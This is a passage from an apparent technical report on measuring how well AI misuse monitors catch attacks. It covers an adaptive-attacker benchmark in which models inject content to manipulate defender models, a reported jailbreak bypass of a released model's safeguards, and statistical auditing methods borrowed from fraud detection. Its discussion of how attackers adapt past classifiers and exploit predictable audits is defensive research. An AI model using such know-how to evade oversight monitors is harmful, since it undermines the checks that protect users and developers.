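Holding out a family of attacks doesn't guarantee a hard test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluated a detector for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions, leaving out one of four attack families at a time. Average recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, with no false positives. The detector may have found something that all such attacks must share. Or the four families, which all pursue the same goal, may be so alike that leaving one out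 removes very little. Four families are too few to decide between these explanations, however many prompts each contains.

Family splits have a general limitation when used to predict how a monitor will do against the next new technique, because each technique counts as only one observation. A thousand prompts that use the same technique give a precise estimate for that technique but add almost no evidence about the next one.

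### Attackers who respond during the test

All three splits use attacks that already exist. Once a defence is deployed, an attacker can watch what it does and try something else. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much difference this makes. It has 21 scenarios in which a language model, the defender, does an office task while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the defender reviews expense claims, the attacker writes the justification, and the attack succeeds if the defender approves the claim. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds.

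In the first round, the attacks succeeded in 3 of the 945 contests, or 0.3%. The success rate rose to 3.7% by the third round, 9.0% by the tenth and 11.4% by the fifteenth, and was still rising when the contests ended. Rates for individual defenders ranged from 0 to 1% in the first round and from 7.9% to 16.8% after 15 rounds. The computing budget determined the number of rounds, so even the final figures are not a natural limit on the success rate.

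Some of that rise could come from having more tries. To check, the researchers took three of the scenarios and gave attackers 15 attempts, either with or without a memory of what had happened so far. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with memory and in none without it. At least in these scenarios, learning from the defender's responses accounted for most of the attackers' success.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks word for word. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model that had originally fallen for them, but in only 12% against the other two models. If a developer replaced one model with another and reran the old attacks, most would fail because they had been adapted to the old model. The new model would look far safer, even though live attackers might do just as well against it as against the old one.

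The defenders here were models doing tasks rather than separate monitors, and each combination of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests. The attackers also received feedback from the scoring program, which real attackers may lack, and some real defences are harder to probe. When defenders could remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate in one set of scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. The percentages therefore should not be applied to a deployed misuse classifier, though its results would probably also differ between a first attempt and a fifteenth.

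Fomin cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences. That work concluded that static tests overstate robustness.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 was a public test of this kind. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's stronger safeguards made a general release acceptable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried and how varied their attempts were. Anthropic had said at launch that someone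 would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a narrower way past the safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to the US Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening, three days after the release.

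Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its view, the technique breached only the classifiers' safety margin and did not expose any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Herrera and Nolan report that government officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. At a July congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls said the decision rested on the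 government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* suggests that part of the concern was about who might obtain the model, a concern no detection rate could have settled.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly criticised the government. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the official response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work, which it ought to support. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. However, Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison with other models itself.

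The comparison is still good evidence, because anyone with the report could repeat it. If weaker models that were already public could do everything in the report, the report describes little added danger. But the comparison can't show how much more a skilled attacker might have done with the same technique, since a demonstration sets only a lower limit on what a bypass can do. The officials may have considered this, but they have not published an analysis that would let outsiders judge.

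Both sides agreed that the safeguards had let through something they were supposed to block, but disagreed about whether to label it as an attack that matters. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

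In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained it on new data. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement reports an 85% cut in diverted biology requests but doesn't give the detection rate before or after the change.

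### What "over 99%" establishes

The 99% score for the retrained cybersecurity classifier covers only the technique that Anthropic trained it to block. Such a test is close to the random split within a single family described above. The monitor has already been trained on close variants of everything in the test, so a competent repair should score that high.

A harder test had already taken place. The classifier that Anthropic released on 9 June had never trained on Amazon's technique, so the technique was in effect a held-out attack family that arrived after the training date. The classifier let it through. That is one observation of how Anthropic's monitor handles new techniques, which is not enough to estimate a rate. Retraining moved the technique from the unseen attacks to the seen ones but did not change that observation.

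In one experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. In a third, where the defender had to keep a secret, there were 18 successes both before and after the change. The repair worked very well on the weakness it addressed but had no measurable effect on a different one. These attackers could at least respond to the new paragraph, so the two zeros are stronger evidence that the repair worked than a replay of old attacks would have been.

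One way to estimate how well a monitor will block new attack techniques is to list the techniques a red team has tried in order of discovery, train the monitor on those known before each date, and count how many later ones it blocks the first time they are used against it. In an invented example, if the monitor blocked 6 of 10 new techniques, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would block in future would run from about 26% to 88%. Testing ten thousand example prompts would hardly narrow the interval, because there would still be only ten techniques. The list must also include techniques that failed. Reported bypasses all worked against the monitor in use at the time, so a list of only those would give that monitor a score of zero by construction. The interval also assumes that the next technique will be about as hard to block as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when attackers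 adapt.

### What a fixed test set is still good for

A collection of old attacks is best used to catch regressions, cases where a new version of a monitor misses attacks that the old version caught. Monitors change often, as Fable 5's did twice in its first two months, and a change meant to reduce false alarms can easily make a monitor miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's check on the retrained biology classifier was a regression test.

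A fixed set of attacks is particularly sensitive to differences between two versions of a monitor because both face the same cases. Suppose the old version catches 980 of 1,000 known attacks and the new one catches 960. The developer can ignore the attacks on which the two versions agree and look only at those on which they differ. If the new version misses 25 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. If the system's output varies from run to run, the developer should repeat each attack several times, because a third of the trials failed in Jain and colleagues' replays even against the original target.

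A low score on old attacks is more informative than a high one, because a monitor that fails on known attacks is unsafe now, whatever attackers invent next. Fraudsters sometimes return to old methods, and industry partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

Fixed test sets of harmless requests stay useful longer than fixed sets of attacks. People who ask about their blood tests are not trying to get past a classifier, so a false-positive rate measured in July is likely to be roughly right in August unless users' habits or the product change. This is one reason to trust Anthropic's estimate of 85% fewer diverted requests more than any detection rate of the same age.

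Once the developer trains the monitor on an attack from a fixed test set, that attack no longer tests how well the monitor handles new techniques. If the developer records when each attack was discovered and when it entered the training data, they can at least tell which results come from attacks the monitor had never seen.

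## How can a developer count attacks that were missed or blocked?

A developer cannot use old attacks to measure how many new ones a monitor is missing. That requires labels on live traffic, and the monitor's own decisions largely determine which labels exist, because blocked purchases produce no fraud reports and few people read unflagged requests. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, tells merchants in its documentation that they have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

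Counting missed or blocked attacks runs into the selective-labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described for bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, and judges do not release people at random. A prediction tool that does well on released defendants may therefore do badly on the others. To get around this, the researchers used courts that assign cases almost at random to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. They took the defendants released by lenient judges and had an algorithm remove the riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared the outcomes of those who remained with the outcomes of the defendants the stricter judge had released. Both groups had been released, so their outcomes were known. According to *Learning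 with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the algorithm did better than some of the judges.

When a monitor blocks everything above one threshold, there is no more lenient decision-maker whose outcomes could show what the blocked requests would have done. The monitor's raw records can also overstate or understate its detection rate. If reviewers label only flagged requests, the records include only attacks the monitor caught, so the rate appears to be 100%. The rate appears to be zero if labels come only from payments that went ahead, because the monitor missed every fraud in that group.

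*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) treats a label in a continuous stream of cases as available only if someone sought it and it has had time to arrive. The record is biased if the monitor's decision affects which labels are sought, but only smaller if the choice is random. Prati and de Faria tested the difference on 284,807 real card transactions, about 0.17% of them fraudulent. They kept the label of every transaction their model approved and hid the labels of all but a random tenth of those it flagged. The model's detection rate, calculated from the visible labels alone, was about 43 percentage points too low. Counting each visible flagged transaction ten times brought the average error to within half a point.

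### Letting a random share of blocked payments through

The tenfold counting is an example of inverse-probability weighting. If a case had probability π of receiving a label, it stands for 1/π similar cases, most of which nobody labelled. The estimated number of attacks is then

estimated attacks = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the confirmed attacks.

The formula requires the developer to know each πᵢ, and every πᵢ to be nonzero, but it doesn't require the labelled cases to be typical.

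Stripe deliberately let through a few payments it would otherwise have blocked, to learn whether they were fraudulent. Manapat explained the method with made-up figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below the blocking threshold and go ahead, and 10,000 of these prove fraudulent. Of the 100,000 above the threshold, the company lets a random 5% through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. Because only one in 20 was let through, each of the 4,000 counts as 20. The estimate is therefore 80,000 frauds above the threshold, and the detection rate is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. Without the weighting, the rate would be 4,000/14,000, or 29%.

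Letting 5% through at every score wastes money, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little from its outcome. Manapat recommended a probability that falls as the score rises, so that the company lets through many payments just above the threshold but perhaps only one in 10,000 at the top. The company can set a budget for the resulting fraud, for example $10,000 a month. It can then use the records to test any number of other thresholds and new models, because each record has its own statistical weight.

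Manapat also described a case where blocking fraud made a later model test worse. The company trained a fraud model that tested well, but when it trained another a year later with the same features and method, the test results were much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second model's data lacked much of the fraud that was easiest to recognise. Manapat accepted that fraudsters change their behaviour but did not think this explained so large a drop. A developer without a let-through sample could easily mistake the drop for adversarial drift.

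The method's weaknesses matter more when attackers are adapting. A single payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Prati and de Faria had the same problem when they weighted recent transactions more heavily, which left them the equivalent of about 1.7 frauds to estimate from. The weighted estimate was on average 29 points too low, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Weighting removes the bias of selective labels, but the estimates are still unreliable when there are few recent attacks.

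Fraudsters also retry blocked payments. If each attempt that would normally be blocked had an independent 5% chance of going through, a fraudster who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Retries would also make the statistics unreliable, because they assume independent cases. Manapat's solution was to make one random decision for a whole payment session. If a fraudster can easily open new sessions, the decision would have to apply to something harder to replace, such as the card or the account.

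### Auditing what the monitor passes

To estimate how many attacks the monitor missed, a developer can have experts label an audit sample, which is a set of passed cases chosen at random with known probability. Auditing these cases doesn't let through anything the monitor would have stopped.

Suppose reviewers have confirmed that the monitor caught 5,000 attacks in a period when it passed one million cases. The developer audits 1 in 1,000 of the passed cases, and reviewers find 2 attacks in that sample of 1,000. Each of the 2 represents about 1,000 missed attacks, so the monitor missed an estimated 2,000, and its estimated detection rate is 5,000/(5,000 + 2,000), or 71%.

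Multiplying a count of two attacks by a thousand gives a very imprecise estimate. With 2 attacks in 1,000 cases, the exact 95% interval for the proportion runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%. That means between 240 and 7,200 misses, or a detection rate from 95% down to 41%. The 5,000 catches barely narrow this range. The table shows what larger audits would give if they found attacks at the same rate.

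| Passed cases reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 41% to 95% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 62% to 80% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 67% to 75% |

The last row matches a rule of thumb from YouTube that a relative error of 20% requires roughly 100 confirmed violations (Liu, 2019, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*). At three minutes a case, ten full-time reviewers would need about six weeks to read 50,000 cases, which is long enough for attackers to change tactics.

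If an audit of *n* randomly chosen cases finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of missed attacks is about 3/*n*. Finding none in 1,000 cases would put the upper limit at about 3,000 misses in the million, and the developer could claim a detection rate of at least 63%. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that go to forbidden content. For the rarest violations, Meta takes this approach and publishes only an upper limit.

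Reviewers make mistakes too, and with counts this small, one mistake can change the estimate a lot. The estimated detection rate of 71% would rise to 83% if one of the two attacks was really harmless, or fall to 63% if the reviewers overlooked a third attack. Meta sometimes gives a case to two reviewers and asks a third to settle disagreements.

All this assumes that attackers cannot tell which cases the developer will audit. If a company audits only on weekdays, or only conversations in English, π is zero for everything else, and attackers who notice can move their attacks there. The estimate then looks better even though the real situation is getting worse. Attackers cannot predict the audits if the developer selects cases secretly and at random after the monitor has passed them. Random selection also prevents reviewers from choosing cases that look suspicious to them, which can bias the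 estimate. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, auditors were six times as likely to label a flagged case if it really was positive. Weights that ignored this preference overstated the detection rate by 23 points.

### Where to spend the reviews

Most cases in a uniform audit are obviously harmless. Stratified sampling groups the cases the monitor passed by their scores, samples each group at its own rate, and weights the results to account for those rates.

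In the example above, suppose that 10,000 of the million passed cases scored just below the threshold and that 1,600 of the 2,000 missed attacks are among them. The other 400 are among the 990,000 low-scoring cases. Liu derived a rule for dividing the reviews: sample each group at a rate proportional to the square root of the share of violations in it. Under this rule, only about 170 of 1,000 reviews go to the high-scoring group and 830 go to the low-scoring one, because each attack found in the much larger group has a large effect on the estimated total. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is then about 750, compared with about 1,400 for a uniform audit of the same size, which would need about 3.6 times as many reviews to do as well.

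The gain can be misleading because in about 7 out of 10 such audits, the 830 low-scoring cases will contain no attacks. The usual formula then estimates zero attacks in that group with zero uncertainty, which makes the interval too narrow. Liu warned of this effect and recommended the stratified Wilson interval, which performed better on YouTube's problem.

Attackers who adapt will tend to move into the group that the developer checks least. Liu expected this on YouTube, where people might upload more of the videos that are hard for classifiers to recognise. The proposed protection is to draw a fixed fraction λ of the sample, usually between 10% and 50%, at random from all traffic. No sampled case then gets more than 1/λ times the weight it would have in a plain random audit. With λ at 20%, a sudden increase in low-scoring attacks can still surprise the developer, but no single attack can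 change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

Pinterest applies this kind of sampling every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, reported that sampling by risk score as well as by number of views yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In a simulation, they made the risk score progressively worse at recognising violations, as evasive posters might. The estimates remained almost unbiased, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider, so a developer who tracks their width could notice the problem. Raising the score to the fourth power, which makes sampling depend on it more heavily, made the intervals nearly three times as wide as using it unchanged.

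### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Pinterest can afford daily audits because a language model does most of the labelling. According to Dobi and colleagues, this saves more than 90% of the cost of human review and produces labels within a day. But the base-rate problem applies to the labeller too. If 0.1% of cases are violations and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless cases, about half of the cases it marks are harmless.

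A developer who knows the model's error rates can correct for them. With *r* for the share of violations the model recognises and *f* for the share of harmless cases it wrongly marks, the correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

If *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, a measured prevalence of 0.19% becomes 0.10%. But *f* is hard to know precisely. If human reviewers check 10,000 harmless cases and find that the model wrongly marked 10, the 95% interval for *f* is about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.16%. Pinterest draws the cases for its human checks from the same random sample it uses to estimate prevalence, so that the measured error rates apply to that traffic.

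Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine the two kinds of label. The machine labels a very large number of cases, and humans label a small random subset of them. The developer takes the machine's average over the large set and adds the average difference between human and machine on the small one:

estimate = machine average on all cases + average of (human − machine) on the human-labelled cases.

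The estimate is unbiased even if the machine is inaccurate, because the second term cancels the machine's average error. The estimate's precision depends on how often the two disagree.

That condition is hard to meet when attacks are rare, because the machine helps only if its errors are rarer than the attacks. Suppose humans read a random 10,000 of the million passed cases, which include 2,000 missed attacks. Without the machine, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 450. Adding a machine with 99.8% accuracy leaves it at about 450, because the machine mislabels 2,000 cases, as many as there are attacks. At 99.98% accuracy, the standard error falls to about 140.

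Developers can do better by sending human reviewers mainly the cases that the automated labeller flags, as in stratified sampling. They will then quickly learn how many of the flags are correct. However, attacks that the labeller misses remain as hard to find as before, and if the labeller and the monitor are similar models, the monitor will have missed many of the same attacks.

Some methods replace missing labels with the model's own scores, adjusted to match the available labels. On the card transactions, Prati and de Faria's version estimated the detection rate to within 1 point, but its error grew to 14 points when labels also arrived late. This adjustment assumes that a given score still corresponds to the same likelihood of an attack, and attackers who learn to produce low scores undermine that assumption.

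### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

A developer can estimate how many attacks a monitor missed, without reading random traffic, by running a second detector that looks for the same attacks. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If the monitor catches *a* attacks, the second detector catches *b*, and *m* attacks are in both sets, then the monitor's detection rate is about *m*/*b* and the total number of attacks is about *ab*/*m*. For example, if the monitor catches 5,000 attacks and the second detector catches 700, of which the monitor also caught 500, the estimated detection rate is 500/700, or 71%, and the estimated total is 7,000.

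The calculation requires the two detectors to be independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch an attack the monitor missed as any other attack. Two monitors are rarely independent. In a hypothetical case, 6,000 attacks are plain and 4,000 are disguised. The monitor catches 80% of the plain attacks and 5% of the disguised ones, or 5,000 in all, so its true detection rate is 50%. The second detector catches 10% of the plain attacks and 1% of the disguised ones, or 640 in all. If the detectors are independent within each kind of attack, they share 482 catches. The monitor's estimated detection rate is then 482/640, or 75%, which implies about 1,600 misses when there are really 5,000.

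Shared blind spots nearly always make the monitor look better in this way. An attack that neither detector can catch doesn't affect any of the three counts, so the counts can't show how many such attacks there were. Adding a third detector can expose some dependence between the other two, but it can't reveal what all three miss. Adaptation worsens the problem, because attackers who have reworded a request until it passes one text classifier will often have got it past a second one too.

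The most useful second detector therefore uses different evidence. In payments, a cardholder's complaint does not depend on how the fraud model scored the purchase. For AI misuse, tips from outside investigators or evidence from a seized computer would be comparable, but they are scarce and overrepresent offenders who got caught. The monitor must also not influence which cases the second detector finds. If investigators open cases only on accounts that the monitor has flagged, the overlap will be close to 100% however many attacks the monitor misses.

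### Planted attacks

A developer can also send its own attacks through the live system and count how many the monitor stops. Oest and colleagues did this with imitation phishing sites, launched with PayPal's permission, and exposed a fault in the reporting system that testing a classifier on stored data would not have revealed. The developer can plant as many attacks as it likes and knows in advance that each one is an attack. If the monitor stops 900 of 1,000 planted attacks, the 95% interval for the share it stops is 88% to 92%.

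That precision applies only to the planted attacks. In the earlier example, attackers shifted from attacks caught 95% of the time toward attacks caught 45% of the time. The real catch rate fell to 55%, but the rate measured on planted attacks in the old proportions would have stayed at 90%.

A developer can partly remedy this by using planted attacks to measure the detection rate for each kind of attack, and real catches to estimate the mix. Suppose that this month the monitor caught 1,900 real attacks of the first kind and 3,600 of the second. Dividing by the detection rates gives 1,900/0.95 = 2,000 and 3,600/0.45 = 8,000 attacks, so the monitor caught 5,500 of 10,000, or 55%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with the chance of being caught in place of the chance of being audited. It detects the fall in the overall rate without any audit of passed traffic, as long as planted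 attacks are as hard to catch as real ones of the same kind and no third kind has appeared. Both conditions become less likely to hold over time. Planted attacks become less representative of real ones as attackers refine their methods, and this happens faster if the developer trains the monitor on the planted attacks.

Developers can also use planted cases to check reviewers. If a developer slips 50 known attacks into the audit queue and the reviewers recognise 40, each attack they find in the real sample should count as about 1.25 attacks. The reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are planted, for the same reason that attackers must not be able to predict the audits.

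### When no attack may be let through

Stripe could set a monthly budget for fraud because a fraudulent payment costs a known and limited amount. No developer could justify letting attacks through on purpose when the monitor guards against help with biological weapons. Letting through 5% of 5,000 caught attacks would provide useful statistics, but it would mean answering 250 of them, and one could be enough to cause a disaster.

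Blocking a case loses less information if the case can still be labeled. A blocked payment usually can't be, because its label depends on what happens after the payment goes through. The text of a blocked request to an AI model is still available, so an expert can review a random sample of these requests without the model answering them. The developer could also have the model complete its answer in isolation, show the answer only to reviewers, and judge whether it would have been dangerous. Neither method establishes who the user was or what they intended, so some cases will stay ambiguous.

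For blocked requests that experts cannot classify, the developer can report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for estimating a single figure. Every case must have some chance of being labeled, and among cases that look alike on record, whether a case gets labeled must not depend on its true label. Without these conditions, the data support only bounds. Suppose the monitor blocked 6,000 requests, and experts are sure that 5,000 were attacks but cannot decide about the other 1,000. With 2,000 estimated misses, the detection rate is 5,000/7,000 = 71% if all the doubtful requests were harmless, and 6,000/8,000 = 75% if all were attacks. The doubtful blocks make a difference of 4 points, whereas sampling error in the 1,000-case audit made a difference of more than 50. For a monitor of this kind, refusing to let anything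 through therefore adds little uncertainty about the detection rate compared with the difficulty of finding misses.

Deliberately allowing some borderline requests may still be acceptable. For instance, answering a small random sample of the mildest requests in Anthropic's safety margin would show how much legitimate work the margin blocks. The results would apply only to those mildest requests, because, as Prati and de Faria point out, an estimate can't be validated for cases that have no chance of being audited.

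Any developer can still audit the traffic its monitor passed, but catastrophic attacks are so rare that an audit will usually find none. In the table of ten million requests at the start of this report, the monitor missed 10 attacks, so reviewers picking unflagged requests at random would have to read about a million to find one. If an audit of 100,000 requests found no attacks, the monitor could still be missing as many as 30 per million, or about 300 in ten million requests.

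## What can be concluded before most labels have arrived?

An audit finds missed attacks by searching for them, but in payment fraud, cardholders also report many of them. Their complaints take weeks to arrive, much longer than investigators take to confirm the frauds that the monitor caught. A detection rate calculated from the labels received so far therefore includes nearly all the catches but few of the misses, and it is too high until the complaints arrive.

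### Scaling up a partial count

Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, when many of last week's cases have yet to reach the health authority. They estimate the current total from the reports so far and the usual pattern of delays, a method they call nowcasting.

The table below uses invented numbers. Each row covers the frauds that a monitor missed in one week, and each column shows how many of them victims had reported by the time the frauds reached a given age. For simplicity, every fraud's age counts from the start of its week, and no reports arrive after four weeks.

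| Week of the fraud | Within 1 week | Within 2 weeks | Within 3 weeks | Within 4 weeks | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 | 52 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 24 | 58 | 96 | – | 120 |
| Week 3 | 16 | 40 | – | – | 80 |
| Week 4 (last week) | 30 | – | – | – | 150 |

The estimator is

estimated total = reports so far / *F*(*s*),

where *F*(*s*) is the share of reports that usually arrive by age *s*. The developer works out *F* by comparing neighbouring columns, using only the weeks that have an entry in both. From the first column to the second, weeks 1 to 3 grew from 60 reports to 150, a factor of 2.5. From the second to the third, weeks 1 and 2 grew from 110 to 176, a factor of 1.6. Week 1 then grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. The three factors multiply to 5, so *F* is 20% at one week, and last week's 30 reports point to 150 frauds.

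Missed fraud has risen by an estimated 50%, although the latest raw counts (100, 96, 40 and 30) look like a 70% fall.

If each fraud independently had a 20% chance of surfacing within a week, 30 reports would be compatible with about 109 to 206 frauds (a 95% interval). That interval treats the 20% as known, although it is the part of the estimate most likely to be wrong. If victims notice a new scheme more slowly, and only 10% of its frauds surface within a week, the same 30 reports suggest 300 frauds rather than 150. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the count alone, because 20% of 150 and 10% of 300 are both 30. The developer's figure for *F*, the share of frauds that surface in the first week, is also always out of date, because it has to come from an earlier week whose slowest reports are already in.

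Late labels also lengthen the period a developer has to look back over. Prati and de Faria derive how long a window must be to have a chosen probability of containing at least one labelled attack. If 1 case in 1,000 is an attack and labels arrive immediately, a window of about 3,000 cases gives a probability of 95%. A fixed delay lengthens the window by exactly the delay. A service with 1,000 cases a day would therefore need about 3 days with immediate labels and about 33 days with a 30-day delay, just to have a 95% chance of at least one labelled attack.

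### Treating the delay as a survival time

The table treats all frauds alike, but some kinds surface faster than others. Advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy something up to a month after seeing an advertisement. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with it by adding a second model for the delay, of the kind that survival analysis uses for the time until an event. The first model gives the probability *p* that a customer will ever buy. The second gives the time until the purchase, which Chapelle assumed to be exponentially distributed with a rate λ. A customer who has bought nothing after *e* days either never will or has not done so yet, so

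P(no purchase by age *e*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* exp(−λ*e*).

For fraud, a complaint takes the place of the purchase. The probability that a payment nobody has complained about is fraudulent all the same is then

*p* exp(−λ*e*) / [(1 − *p*) + *p* exp(−λ*e*)].

Suppose 1% of some kind of payment is fraudulent and complaints about fraud take 14 days on average. The probability that a payment with no complaint so far is fraudulent is 1% on the day of the payment, 0.37% after 14 days and 0.05% after 42 days. If the company presumes payments genuine after 30 days, it will record about 12% of the frauds as genuine.

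Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) note in *Display advertising* that a model ignoring purchase delays underestimates how many people will buy, while a joint model of purchases and delays is less biased but slow to compute.

The exponential assumption can mislead. It implies that if 20% of reports arrive in the first week, 36% will have arrived by the end of the second, but the table above has 50%. Dividing week 3's 40 reports by 36% instead of 50% would give an estimate of 111 frauds instead of 80. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) does not assume a particular shape for the delay distribution. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into daily bins, with a last bin for anything longer, and predicts the bin from features of the user, the item and the context. A fraud department could use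 the same approach to estimate a separate delay pattern for each kind of fraud, but only if it had followed enough frauds of that kind to the end, which it can't have done for a new scheme.

### Why attackers benefit from slow harm

Past delays in shoppers' purchases are a fair guide to future ones because shoppers gain nothing by buying late. But fraudsters benefit when fraud takes longer to discover. In the system that Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, the card company blocks a card as soon as it finds fraud on it, so a stolen card stays useful until then. Fraudsters therefore have a reason to prefer slow schemes even if they know nothing about the developer's statistics. Quick schemes also end sooner, so slow ones make up a larger share of those still running.

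The next table tracks one week's missed frauds in two cases that start with the same 30 reports. The second case has twice as many frauds, and they surface half as fast. The last column shows what the developer would estimate in the second case using the usual delay pattern.

| Weeks since the frauds | Reports: 150 frauds, usual speed | Reports: 300 frauds, half speed | Estimate in the half-speed case |
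|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 105 | 131 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 150 | 300 | – |

The estimate never rises above 150. At four weeks the number of reports equals the developer's first forecast, so the forecast appears to have been right. If the developer stops counting then, the other 150 frauds are never counted. The attackers have doubled the number of successful frauds by moving to the slower scheme, without hurting the monitor's reputation.

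The timing of the reports offers a clue. After two weeks, the usual pattern would split 60 reports into 24 from the first week and 36 from the second, but here the split is 30 and 30. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about one time in nine, so the developer could easily dismiss it. By the fourth week, chance alone would produce a deviation as large as the one observed only about 6 times in 1,000. The deviation would be harder to detect if the slow scheme were mixed in with ordinary fraud, as it usually would be.

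For AI misuse, *F* is mostly guesswork. Suppose no harm from a model has come to light. If 20% of incidents usually surfaced in the time that has passed, the 95% upper limit on the number of incidents would be about 3/0.2 = 15. If 1% did, it would be 300. Nobody has a long enough record of such incidents to say which percentage is closer. An AI developer can use nowcasting with more confidence on its own backlog of expert reviews, because it knows when each case joined the queue and attackers have less influence over how fast the reviewers work. But ambiguous cases probably take longest to review, and they may turn out to be harmful more or less often than the rest.

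### Quick labels from investigators, slow labels from victims

In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a model ranks payments by risk, and investigators label the riskiest ones by phoning the cardholders. The other labels come later, when customers dispute payments or a deadline passes.

The two sets of labels differ in which payments they cover, as well as in age. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) that perhaps half of the payments investigators check are fraudulent, whereas frauds are typically under 1% of all payments. The monitor also chooses which payments investigators check. A classifier trained only on these payments learns to tell frauds from suspicious-looking genuine payments, and may do badly on ordinary payments, which are the majority.

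The same researchers compared two methods on two real datasets. One pooled all the labels to train a single classifier, and the other trained one classifier on the quick labels and another on the slow ones, then averaged their scores. Separate training made the alerts substantially more precise. In a pooled training set, the recent labels are too few to have much influence. Separate training also did better in the researchers' later experiments, on more than 75 million online payments over three years.

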